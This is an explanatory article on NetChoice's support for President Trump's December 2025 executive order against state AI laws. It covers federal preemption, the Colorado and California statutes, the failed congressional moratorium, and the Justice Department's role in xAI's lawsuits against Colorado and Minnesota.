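# NetChoice and President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

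## NetChoice and the dispute over state AI laws before the order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. NetChoice, a Washington trade association of internet and technology companies, applauded the order. Congress had passed no general statute on AI by then, so most AI-specific rules for American companies came from state legislatures. NetChoice had spent much of 2025 asking the federal government to replace those state rules with a single national policy.

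### The association and its lawsuits

NetChoice began in 2001 with support from online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce. Its *About Us* page gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". Amazon, Google, Meta and X were already members when Pluribus News profiled the group in *The tech group challenging state efforts to protect kids online*. By January 2026 the members also included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the driverless-car company Waymo. Several companies that state AI laws regulate therefore pay for NetChoice's work, though it notes in its filings that its views are not necessarily those of its members.

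Outside Washington, people mostly know NetChoice for its lawsuits. An early suit won an injunction (a court order blocking enforcement) against a Maine law on minors' use of online services, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. NetChoice set up a litigation centre in March 2023. By September 2024, according to LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States* (2024), it had filed ten suits against new state laws, mostly on social media and children's safety, and had won temporary injunctions in nine. It filed ten more cases in 2025. NetChoice (2025) counted four permanent injunctions that year, three against age-verification or parental-consent laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana, and one against a Maryland rule that barred companies from telling customers a digital advertising tax had raised their prices.

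Appeals courts have been less favorable to NetChoice. In 2025 they let Florida and Mississippi enforce their laws while NetChoice's challenges continued. The Ohio victory also looks less secure now. A federal appeals court ruled in that case on 18 June 2026, and the law remains on hold only because the court suspended its decision pending Supreme Court review, according to NetChoice's *Litigation Center*. NetChoice continues to sue. When *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a challenge to that state's warning labels for websites, the association's site listed 27 cases against 18 states and the city of Chicago.

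*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the most important of these cases. NetChoice and another trade group had challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court treated a platform's choices in compiling a feed as expression under the First Amendment, but it sent both cases back to the lower courts without striking down either law. The plaintiffs had challenged the laws as a whole. *Far From a Punt*, a critical reading by the privacy group EPIC, stressed that such a challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh its constitutional ones".

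The Court did not rule on AI models in *Moody*, but NetChoice has since extended the ruling's reasoning to them. In support of a 2026 lawsuit over Colorado's AI act, it argued that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgement. In 2025, it fought AI bills mainly by lobbying, and its own review of that year's court cases mentions no challenge to an AI statute.

### How federal law displaces state law

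The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution and the federal laws made under it "the supreme Law of the Land". When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, judges must apply the federal one. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can explicitly preempt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws at once, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left the states no room to regulate it.

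All of these routes begin with Congress. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only within powers that Congress gave the agency, and courts are more reluctant to find preemption by regulation, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025) points out. An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch and cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Even Congress is limited, because the Supreme Court has read the Tenth Amendment to forbid direct federal commands to state legislatures. A preemption statute must therefore give private parties rights or duties that state law may not override.

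For a trade association, federal preemption has clear advantages over First Amendment suits, which challenge one statute at a time, take years and may fail on appeal. One sentence in an act of Congress could override dozens of state laws, including those that do not violate free speech rights.

### What the states had passed

Two statutes drew most of the criticism in 2025. One was Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 act covering "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance or medical care. It required developers (companies that build an AI system or intentionally and substantially modify one) and deployers (businesses in Colorado that use a high-risk system, such as employers, lenders or landlords) to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". This meant unlawful differences in treatment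 or outcome that disfavour people on grounds such as race, age, sex or disability. Deployers also had to assess their systems' effects, tell people when AI played a part in such a decision, and offer a way to appeal unfavourable decisions.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The act also protects employees who report safety concerns.

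Other state laws addressed narrower problems. Tennessee gave people a property right in their own voice, including AI imitations of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* defends a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier models, and NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a letter urging Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it because it would add to the "growing patchwork".

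The campaign against state AI laws rested on the claim that they formed a "patchwork", and the evidence for this was mixed. NetChoice and the White House both cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law. Crowell & Moring put the number enacted over three years in the "scores". In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* counted five states with significant AI-related laws. The two best-known statutes did not contradict each other, and a company could obey both by completing two sets of paperwork. NetChoice's stronger objection was that Colorado's act would bind a developer with no presence in the state if its system affected a single resident.

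Neither law was in force when Trump signed the December 2025 order. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. Colorado's legislature had postponed its act to June 2026 and then repealed it, as *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that July.

### Congress refuses a moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most laws regulating AI to that year's budget bill. The proposal contained no federal AI rules. NetChoice called it "commendable" and warned that the states' bills would bury American innovators in regulation. In the same statement, Patrick Hedger, the association's director of policy, asked Congress to also pass AI legislation with "clear rules of the road at the federal level". NetChoice thus wanted a federal framework from the start but was willing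 to accept the ban on state enforcement first.

The House passed the bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, championed a version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states with AI regulations would lose access to funds. NetChoice is one of 41 names on the committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* for the moratorium, along with Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, though the list does not name the measure. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians and its voice law, helped lead the opposition, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

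The White House published its AI Action Plan later that month. NetChoice praised the plan's focus on cutting red tape and said the Biden administration, by contrast, had wanted to "command and control" the industry. NetChoice's statement did not mention state laws. The plan was milder on those laws than the moratorium. It proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

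In September Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act. NetChoice also applauded that bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee included the group in its *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) explained that the bill would let AI developers apply for waivers from federal regulations while they test or temporarily offer products. It would not have addressed the patchwork of state AI laws.

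NetChoice's fullest statement of its position came on 27 October, in a comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public which federal rules hold AI back. Hedger (2025), in *Comment for the Record*, wrote that a "fractured, 50-state patchwork" creates impossible compliance burdens and gives foreign rivals an advantage. With no moratorium in sight, he suggested that the administration rewrite the voluntary guide to managing AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Some state laws refer to this guide. Colorado's act told deployers to consider it when they set up their risk programmes, and gave companies that followed it a defence against enforcement. Rewriting the guide would change what those laws require in practice without repealing them. Hedger offered this as a way to get more consistency "until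 a full federal framework can be adopted".

The idea is clever, but one of its examples was wrong. To show that state laws rely on the federal guide, NetChoice quoted a law firm's September 2024 article that described a California frontier-model bill as if it imposed requirements. Newsom had vetoed the bill that same month, more than a year before NetChoice filed its comment.

Hedger's argument on discrimination is harder to dismiss. The Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and other statutes already forbid biased decisions in employment, lending and housing, whatever technology a company uses. He added that state consumer-protection and civil-rights laws apply to AI too, so in his view a special AI statute duplicates existing law. NetChoice's case against AI-specific state laws thus relied partly on general state laws remaining in place. A supporter of Colorado's act could reply that rejected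 applicants can hardly invoke those laws unless they know an algorithm played a part, which the act's notices were meant to tell them.

In its comment, NetChoice did not ask for an executive order against the states. This proves little, since the White House had asked only about federal rules. The comment does show what NetChoice meant by a national standard for data privacy, for which it had drafted a model bill. The bill would override state privacy laws, but it would also give consumers federal rights, such as the right to have their data deleted, and let state attorneys general enforce them.

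### The leaked draft and the "ONE RULE" order

In November House Republicans looked to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes, for a second chance to preempt state AI laws. This time Trump openly supported them. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* noted that he had made no direct public statement during the summer fight. On 18 November he complained on social media about "overregulation by the States".

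A six-page draft executive order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", leaked the next day. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, described what each agency would do. The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, on grounds including that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* traced that argument to a proposal Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The Commerce Department would list objectionable state laws and restrict some broadband money for states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".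 White House officials would draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The president would not need the last item, the bill, if he could override state law by order. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said, "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop." Crowell & Moring's lawyers expected state laws to stay in effect while agencies carried out the order, and even while federal lawsuits were pending. They also noted that the draft did not define a "burdensome" law.

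NetChoice seems to have made no public comment on the leaked draft. The White House paused the draft within days, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Pauses Draft Order Aimed at Challenging State AI Regulations* (2025). It reportedly held the draft back while Congress argued over the defence bill.

The new attempt at a moratorium failed, as the summer's had. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, backed it, but Democratic senators organised against it and several Republicans disliked it too. Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "crazy" to override states that had acted to protect children. Negotiators released the compromise bill on 7 December without a moratorium. The next day, as Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* reported, Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE Executive Order" that week. "You can't expect a company to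 get 50 Approvals every time," he wrote.

This time NetChoice responded at once. Amy Bos, its vice president of government affairs, said the patchwork of state laws would create a "compliance nightmare" and called the order an important step towards "smart, unified federal policy". The White House had not yet published the order, and Trump did not say in his post whether it would try to preempt state laws or set a national standard. The November draft would not have set a national standard.

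## What the order directs and what NetChoice said about it

Trump signed the order three days after his "ONE RULE" post. The White House published the text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It consists mostly of instructions to federal officials, which closely follow the draft that leaked in November. The order sets no rules for AI companies and does not suspend any state law.

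Trump said he was acting because differing state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, because some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and because some regulate business beyond their own borders. His only example of bias was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results". He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and agencies to act against the most onerous state laws until it did.

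| Section of the order | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 (30 days) |
| 4 | Secretary of commerce | Publish an evaluation that names onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of commerce | Issue a notice that denies BEAD non-deployment funds to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
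| 5(b) | All federal departments and agencies | Assess whether they can attach conditions on AI laws to their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce Department names the onerous laws |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI models and the federal ban on deception | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
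| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a bill that preempts conflicting state AI laws | None |

### How the instructions work

The AI Litigation Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgement. The first argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a court doctrine that limits how much states may burden interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law.

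Much of the rest of the order depends on the Commerce Department's evaluation. A state loses broadband money only if the department names one of its laws, and the FCC's 90 days start only when the department publishes the list. The order defines "onerous" only loosely, as conflicting with a federal policy stated in one sentence about sustaining American "AI dominance" through a minimally burdensome national framework. The department had to list at least two kinds of law: those that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and those that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. It could add others as it saw fit. The task force did not have to wait for the list.

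BEAD non-deployment funds are what remains of a state's federal broadband grant once it has paid for its networks. Figures in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) put the average state's BEAD funding above $700 million, but only the leftover part was at stake. The provision on other grants could reach further. An agency that found it had the legal power could require a state either to pass no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it received the money. A state that signed would in effect accept a temporary moratorium, much like the one Cruz had tied to broadband money in the summer. Congress had voted for neither condition, so agencies would have to find the authority in existing statutes.

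The FTC's task rests on an unusual theory about Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, a state law might require the developer of a model that accurately ranks loan applicants to adjust the ranking so that outcomes differ less between racial groups. Under this theory, the adjusted ranking is less truthful, so a company that offers it deceives people, and the federal ban on deception overrides the state law. The order told the FTC's chairman to explain when such preemption occurs, without asking whether it occurs at all.

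The draft bill must not preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could add further exceptions. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, took the list as a sign that federal officials were less likely to target such laws. But the exceptions apply only to the bill, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

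The order closes with standard limits. Agencies must act within existing law and budgets, and the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a company could not sue an agency for missing a deadline.

### NetChoice's statement

NetChoice's same-day statement, *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, opens with a description of the order that is wrong or misleading on two points.

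NetChoice wrote that the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules" while Congress works on a national rulebook. For that period, the order offers only lawsuits, funding conditions and agency proceedings. It does use the word "preemption" for the FTC's policy statement and the draft bill, and NetChoice's "would" could be read generously as stating a goal. But a start-up founder who relied on the sentence might have stopped preparing for Colorado's act, which was still due to take effect. Congress was also not close to a rulebook, as the second attempt at a moratorium had just failed.

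NetChoice wrote that the order tasks the FCC with "developing transparency rules for AI development" that protect consumers and innovation. But the order requires the agency's chairman to open a proceeding to determine whether to adopt a disclosure standard, and the commission could decide against one. NetChoice added the part about protecting consumers and innovation.

NetChoice did not mention the task force or the funding limits, though both were important parts of the order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) opened by describing an order that would thwart state rules "through lawsuits and funding cuts". NetChoice also did not mention the exceptions, including the one for child safety, an issue over which it often sues states.

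The rest of the statement is Hedger's opinion. He called the federal government "the appropriate regulator to govern interstate commerce like AI tools", a line that Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025) also quoted. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, but states still regulate many products sold nationwide where Congress has not displaced their rules. Hedger's claim is better read as a view about who should write AI-specific rules, since his October comment relied partly on general state laws and so accepted some role for states.

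He was also "particularly encouraged by the Order's focus on protecting the First Amendment", and offered NetChoice's help. The order mentions the First Amendment only once, in the instruction to list laws that force companies to disclose information. That clause still matters a good deal to NetChoice, because the best-known state laws on frontier models work mainly through disclosure and NetChoice had built its court record on free-speech claims. But the First Amendment binds federal agencies too. If a state violates it by making developers publish safety reports, an FCC standard with similar demands could be open to the same challenge. NetChoice welcomed both the First Amendment clause and the FCC proceeding without addressing this.

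The order best fits Hedger's hope that the White House and Congress would set "nationwide standards and a clear rulebook for innovators." Trump asked for a draft bill and wrote that the national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but neither he nor Hedger described the rules that would do this.

### The evidence for a patchwork

Hedger mainly argued that start-ups and small businesses "will greatly struggle" under 50 sets of state rules. NetChoice supported this with Trump's line about "50 Approvals". But neither Colorado's act nor California's frontier law required a company to get state approval before releasing a product. The more serious version of the argument is that states are imposing many different duties, which small firms cannot keep track of or afford to comply with.

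The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 1,033 state AI bills in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, citing an NCSL official, reported that 38 states adopted about 100 measures that year. For 2026, Niparko's *AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) gave NCSL's count as 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. By these counts, the share of bills that became law rose from about a tenth to nearly a fifth. The 2025 share is probably too low, because the legislative tracking firm MultiState had counted 136 new laws by November 2025, in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), and Brennen's centre counted 159 for the whole year.

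Critics reply that these totals are a poor measure of what companies must do. Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, made this case in most detail. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) found that only 26 of MultiState's 136 laws directly regulated AI companies. He then reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33, in 12 states, with rules specifically for developers or deployers. Many of the others set up study committees, paid for university courses or made sexual deepfakes a crime. Hayden saw states acting on much the same concerns, whereas David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had spoken of "fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills.

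Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, conceded in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* that many of the 2025 bills "went nowhere", but argued that small companies struggle to predict which ones will pass. That is a fair point about the work of tracking bills, but Hedger's claim was about red tape, and bills that fail impose no compliance burden.

Hayden's own count is also flawed because it is narrow, since he lists 24 laws on high-stakes automated decisions and 25 on health care, some of which restrict insurers, landlords or employers that use AI. Laws that share concerns also don't impose identical duties. Hayden acknowledges that their definitions and language differ, and compliance lawyers have to deal with those differences. With chatbots, for example, Texas requires age verification on websites with tools for making sexual material harmful to minors, while the chatbot laws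 of California and New Hampshire contain no age check. By July 2026, Brennen had counted 14 new laws that year on companion chatbots and similar products. Most built on the earlier California and New York laws, but Republican-backed bills were more likely to demand strong age verification and parental oversight. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, Engine treated this inconsistency as the central problem, more than any single rule. A chatbot start-up with users in many states therefore has a real complaint, although it could often meet several of these laws at once by following the strictest.

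The complaint is much weaker for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the oversight laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for these models, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, an announcement from another technology trade association, Illinois also requires independent audits, but only of "certain large frontier AI developers". These laws do not target a small company that builds an app on someone else's model. S&P Global cited policy experts at Engine who still expected New York's act to make it harder for start-ups to build products, because of its requirements for the underlying models. That effect would be indirect, and its size would depend on how much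 of the burden large developers passed on.

NetChoice's argument on behalf of start-ups is also in some tension with the interests of its largest members. The opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), published by Fortune, argued that large technology companies can manage the expense of differing state rules, which gives them an advantage over start-ups that cannot. If so, the patchwork NetChoice wants to abolish helps those members compete. They may dislike their own compliance costs more than they value that advantage, or object to what the state laws require.

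Opponents of the patchwork of state laws have offered projections and surveys of its costs. The largest figures come from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) reported on a Chamber model that applied Colorado's act to the whole country. In one scenario, small businesses invested slightly less in AI and the economy lost 92,000 jobs. In another, productivity fell by 1 percent and the loss reached 713,000 jobs by 2030. Because the model applies one law everywhere, it estimates the effect of strict rules rather than of differences between state laws. A federal statute that copied Colorado's would produce the same losses in the model.

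Crenshaw and Richards also cited projected compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses in California. That figure applies only to California and includes the costs of new privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as rules on automated decisions. In the survey they cited, 65 percent of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, but that result does not measure the cost.

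The App Association (2025), a trade group for small software companies, cited an EU-funded study that put compliance at about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. This figure, too, is for regulation in general, and it comes from Europe rather than from American states with differing laws. One of the group's staff wrote more cautiously elsewhere, in a passage that S&P Global quoted, that "the full economic impact remains uncertain". When Jones announced the other trade association's review of state AI laws on 1 December 2026, nearly a year after the order, he wrote that inconsistent rules "can increase compliance costs" but gave no figure.

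## What the order has done to state laws, and the legal objections

The December 2025 order has not voided any state law, and it could not have, because Congress has never given the president power to preempt state AI laws. Defenders of the order can fairly reply that it claims no such power. It directs officials to use powers they already have, such as the power to sue, against a particular kind of state law. The serious legal objections therefore concern the individual powers and differ for each one.

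*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after Trump had warned them not to. Their bills had become narrower, but Levy attributed this to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry.

### Lawsuits, and the case against Colorado

The Justice Department launched the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before its deadline, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reported. The attorney general chairs it, and Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* lists members from across the department, including the office that argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. To get a state law struck down, the task force has to persuade a judge. In Colorado, a private company went to court before the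 task force did.

Elon Musk's company xAI, a NetChoice member that makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. The state's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on 30 June, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. xAI argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the act violates free speech, unlawfully burdens interstate commerce, denies equal protection, and is too vague to obey.

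The order lists the commerce claim first among the task force's arguments. The dormant Commerce Clause most clearly forbids a state to favour its own businesses over outsiders, and Colorado's act did not do that, since a developer in Denver had the same duties as one in California. A challenger must therefore show that the act reached too far beyond the state's borders or burdened trade too heavily. The Supreme Court made this harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court let the ban stand and rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

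The ruling left two possible grounds for a challenge. The Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A majority of the justices also kept a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. xAI made both arguments. It has no offices in Colorado and said the act regulated development that takes place entirely in other states. But the act applied only when a system affected a Colorado resident, which is a connection to Colorado. On the balancing test, xAI would need good evidence of the burden, but the published estimates mostly measure the cost of strict regulation in general.

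xAI's free-speech claim does not depend on such estimates. The company argued that Colorado was forcing it to change what Grok says and to adopt the state's views on racial justice, relying partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*. NetChoice backed the suit on both speech and commerce grounds. The main objection to the speech claim is that Colorado's act dealt with decisions about loans, jobs and housing. A bank that rejects an applicant because of race cannot defend itself on free-speech grounds just because software wrote the refusal, and courts usually let states require businesses to disclose facts. The best reply is that Grok answers questions on every subject as well as summarising résumés for recruiters, so a duty to prevent biased hiring could make xAI alter a model that millions of people use for other things. A judge might accept that reply for a general-purpose model but not for a program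 that only scores tenants.

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the judge agreed the same day and had little choice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to enter an equal-protection case once the attorney general certifies that it has general public importance. This may be why the department relied on equal protection and left the commerce claim to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation. Colorado's law was an obvious target because the order had singled it out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

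The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act made companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". It added in its complaint that a business facing liability would adjust its system whenever results differed by race, even if no court had found anything unlawful. That pressure is real, but the act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it relied on existing civil-rights law to say what counts. Federal employment law has long forbidden some practices with unequal effects, and the department's reasoning would threaten that rule too. The exemption, which the department described loosely, covered using AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for diversity, which is closer to recruitment than to choosing whom to hire. A program that advertised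 jobs to only one race would still raise a hard constitutional question.

No judge has ruled on any of this. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved it on 27 April. Weiser may not penalise or investigate any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the act. The pause also covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, overstated this outcome by writing that the task force "won its first legal challenge" and that the court "fully blocked enforcement".

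The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, repeals and reenacts the provisions of the state's 2024 AI act. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems, and those businesses must notify consumers and make further disclosures after an unfavourable decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it.

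Colorado's leaders had wanted a narrower law for two years before the repeal, so xAI's lawsuit, and indirectly the order, was probably only part of the reason for it. xAI's own complaint documents their unhappiness. Polis signed the 2024 act with "reservations", and he and Weiser said within weeks that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic", but a special session that month only postponed it. No bill to amend the act was before the legislature when xAI sued, and the new law followed five weeks later. The suit probably made a second delay less attractive.

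The case has barely moved since, and by 16 November the docket showed no request for an injunction. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. If the April pause is still in place when Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January, the state's attorney general will be unable to enforce it. xAI will also have to rethink its claims, since a complaint about the old ban on algorithmic discrimination does not easily apply to a law about paperwork and notices.

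### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

The Justice Department played a smaller part in a second xAI case, which did produce a ruling against a state. Minnesota had banned AI tools that let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without joining a case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the filing invoked the December 2025 order. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate parts was broader than the federal one and would cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

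The trial judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. The judge did not assess whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had asked for that order and argued the appeal on free-speech grounds, so it is hard to say how much the department's filing contributed.

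The order's exception for child safety covers only the draft bill and did not help Minnesota. The state says it passed the ban to fight child sexual abuse material, but the Justice Department still opposed it.

In both cases the department supported a company that had already sued. Jung points out that the department would have more difficulty suing alone, and that each suit addresses only one law. A company can show that a state law threatens it with penalties or restricts its speech, but the federal government has to find an injury or legal right of its own, as it did in Colorado with the Civil Rights Act. In November 2026 the department set up another AI task force for a different purpose. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

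### Broadband money and the FCC

The funding conditions would spare the administration from having to win a case against each state law, because a state that wants the money would agree not to enforce its own. Congress can offer states such a bargain. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. But the power to set conditions belongs to Congress, and an agency can add only those that a statute allows. The law authorizing the broadband grants does not mention state AI rules, and the Senate had rejected a provision linking the grants to those rules.

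The Commerce Department's best reply is that the statute gives it discretion over BEAD non-deployment funds. States may spend this leftover money on other uses that the department finds necessary for the programme's goals, and the order told officials to explain how differing AI laws threaten those goals. The connection is weak, because requiring a model developer in San Francisco to publish a safety framework does little to slow the laying of cable in rural California.

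Nobody has had reason to test the argument, because the Commerce Department missed its deadline. As of 22 June 2026, Jung reported, the department had published neither its evaluation of onerous laws nor the funding notice, both more than three months overdue. At the end of July NetChoice was still asking for "public lists" of conflicting state statutes, which suggests the evaluation had still not appeared. A state worried about its broadband grant therefore had no official way to learn which of its laws put the money at risk.

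The delay also held up the FCC, whose 90 days start only with the evaluation. The FCC's authority over AI would be hard to defend in any case. Congress created the commission to regulate communication by wire and radio, and a language model is software that people reach over a network. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let the commission preempt state net-neutrality rules wholesale, because it had given up the regulatory power it would have needed to do so. Its position on AI models is weaker still, because it never had authority over them. The commission could invoke a section of the Communications Act that lets it override state rules preventing companies from offering telecommunications services. That might work against a law that stopped a phone company from using AI to run its network, but hardly against one that required safety reports from model developers.

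### Preemption through the ban on deception

The FTC also missed its deadline, but it published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, nearly four months late. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reported that the commission approved the nine-page document by two votes to none and took public comments until 31 July. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version since.

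Under the proposal, a company may break Section 5 if it secretly steers an AI system away from what its users reasonably expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as outputs distorted towards undisclosed goals, including ideological ones. Obeying a state law would not excuse the company, and the FTC cites Colorado's revised act as a law that might lead a company to steer its system this way. The argument for preemption is that a state cannot require what federal law forbids.

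The FTC's own remedy complicates the argument for preemption. A company can avoid deceiving people by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* presents this as a way to comply with both Section 5 and the state law. The company could adjust its outputs as the state requires and keep a prominent notice saying so. But if it can obey both laws at once, the clearest ground for preemption disappears. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but that is harder to argue for a statute about deception when the company has deceived nobody.

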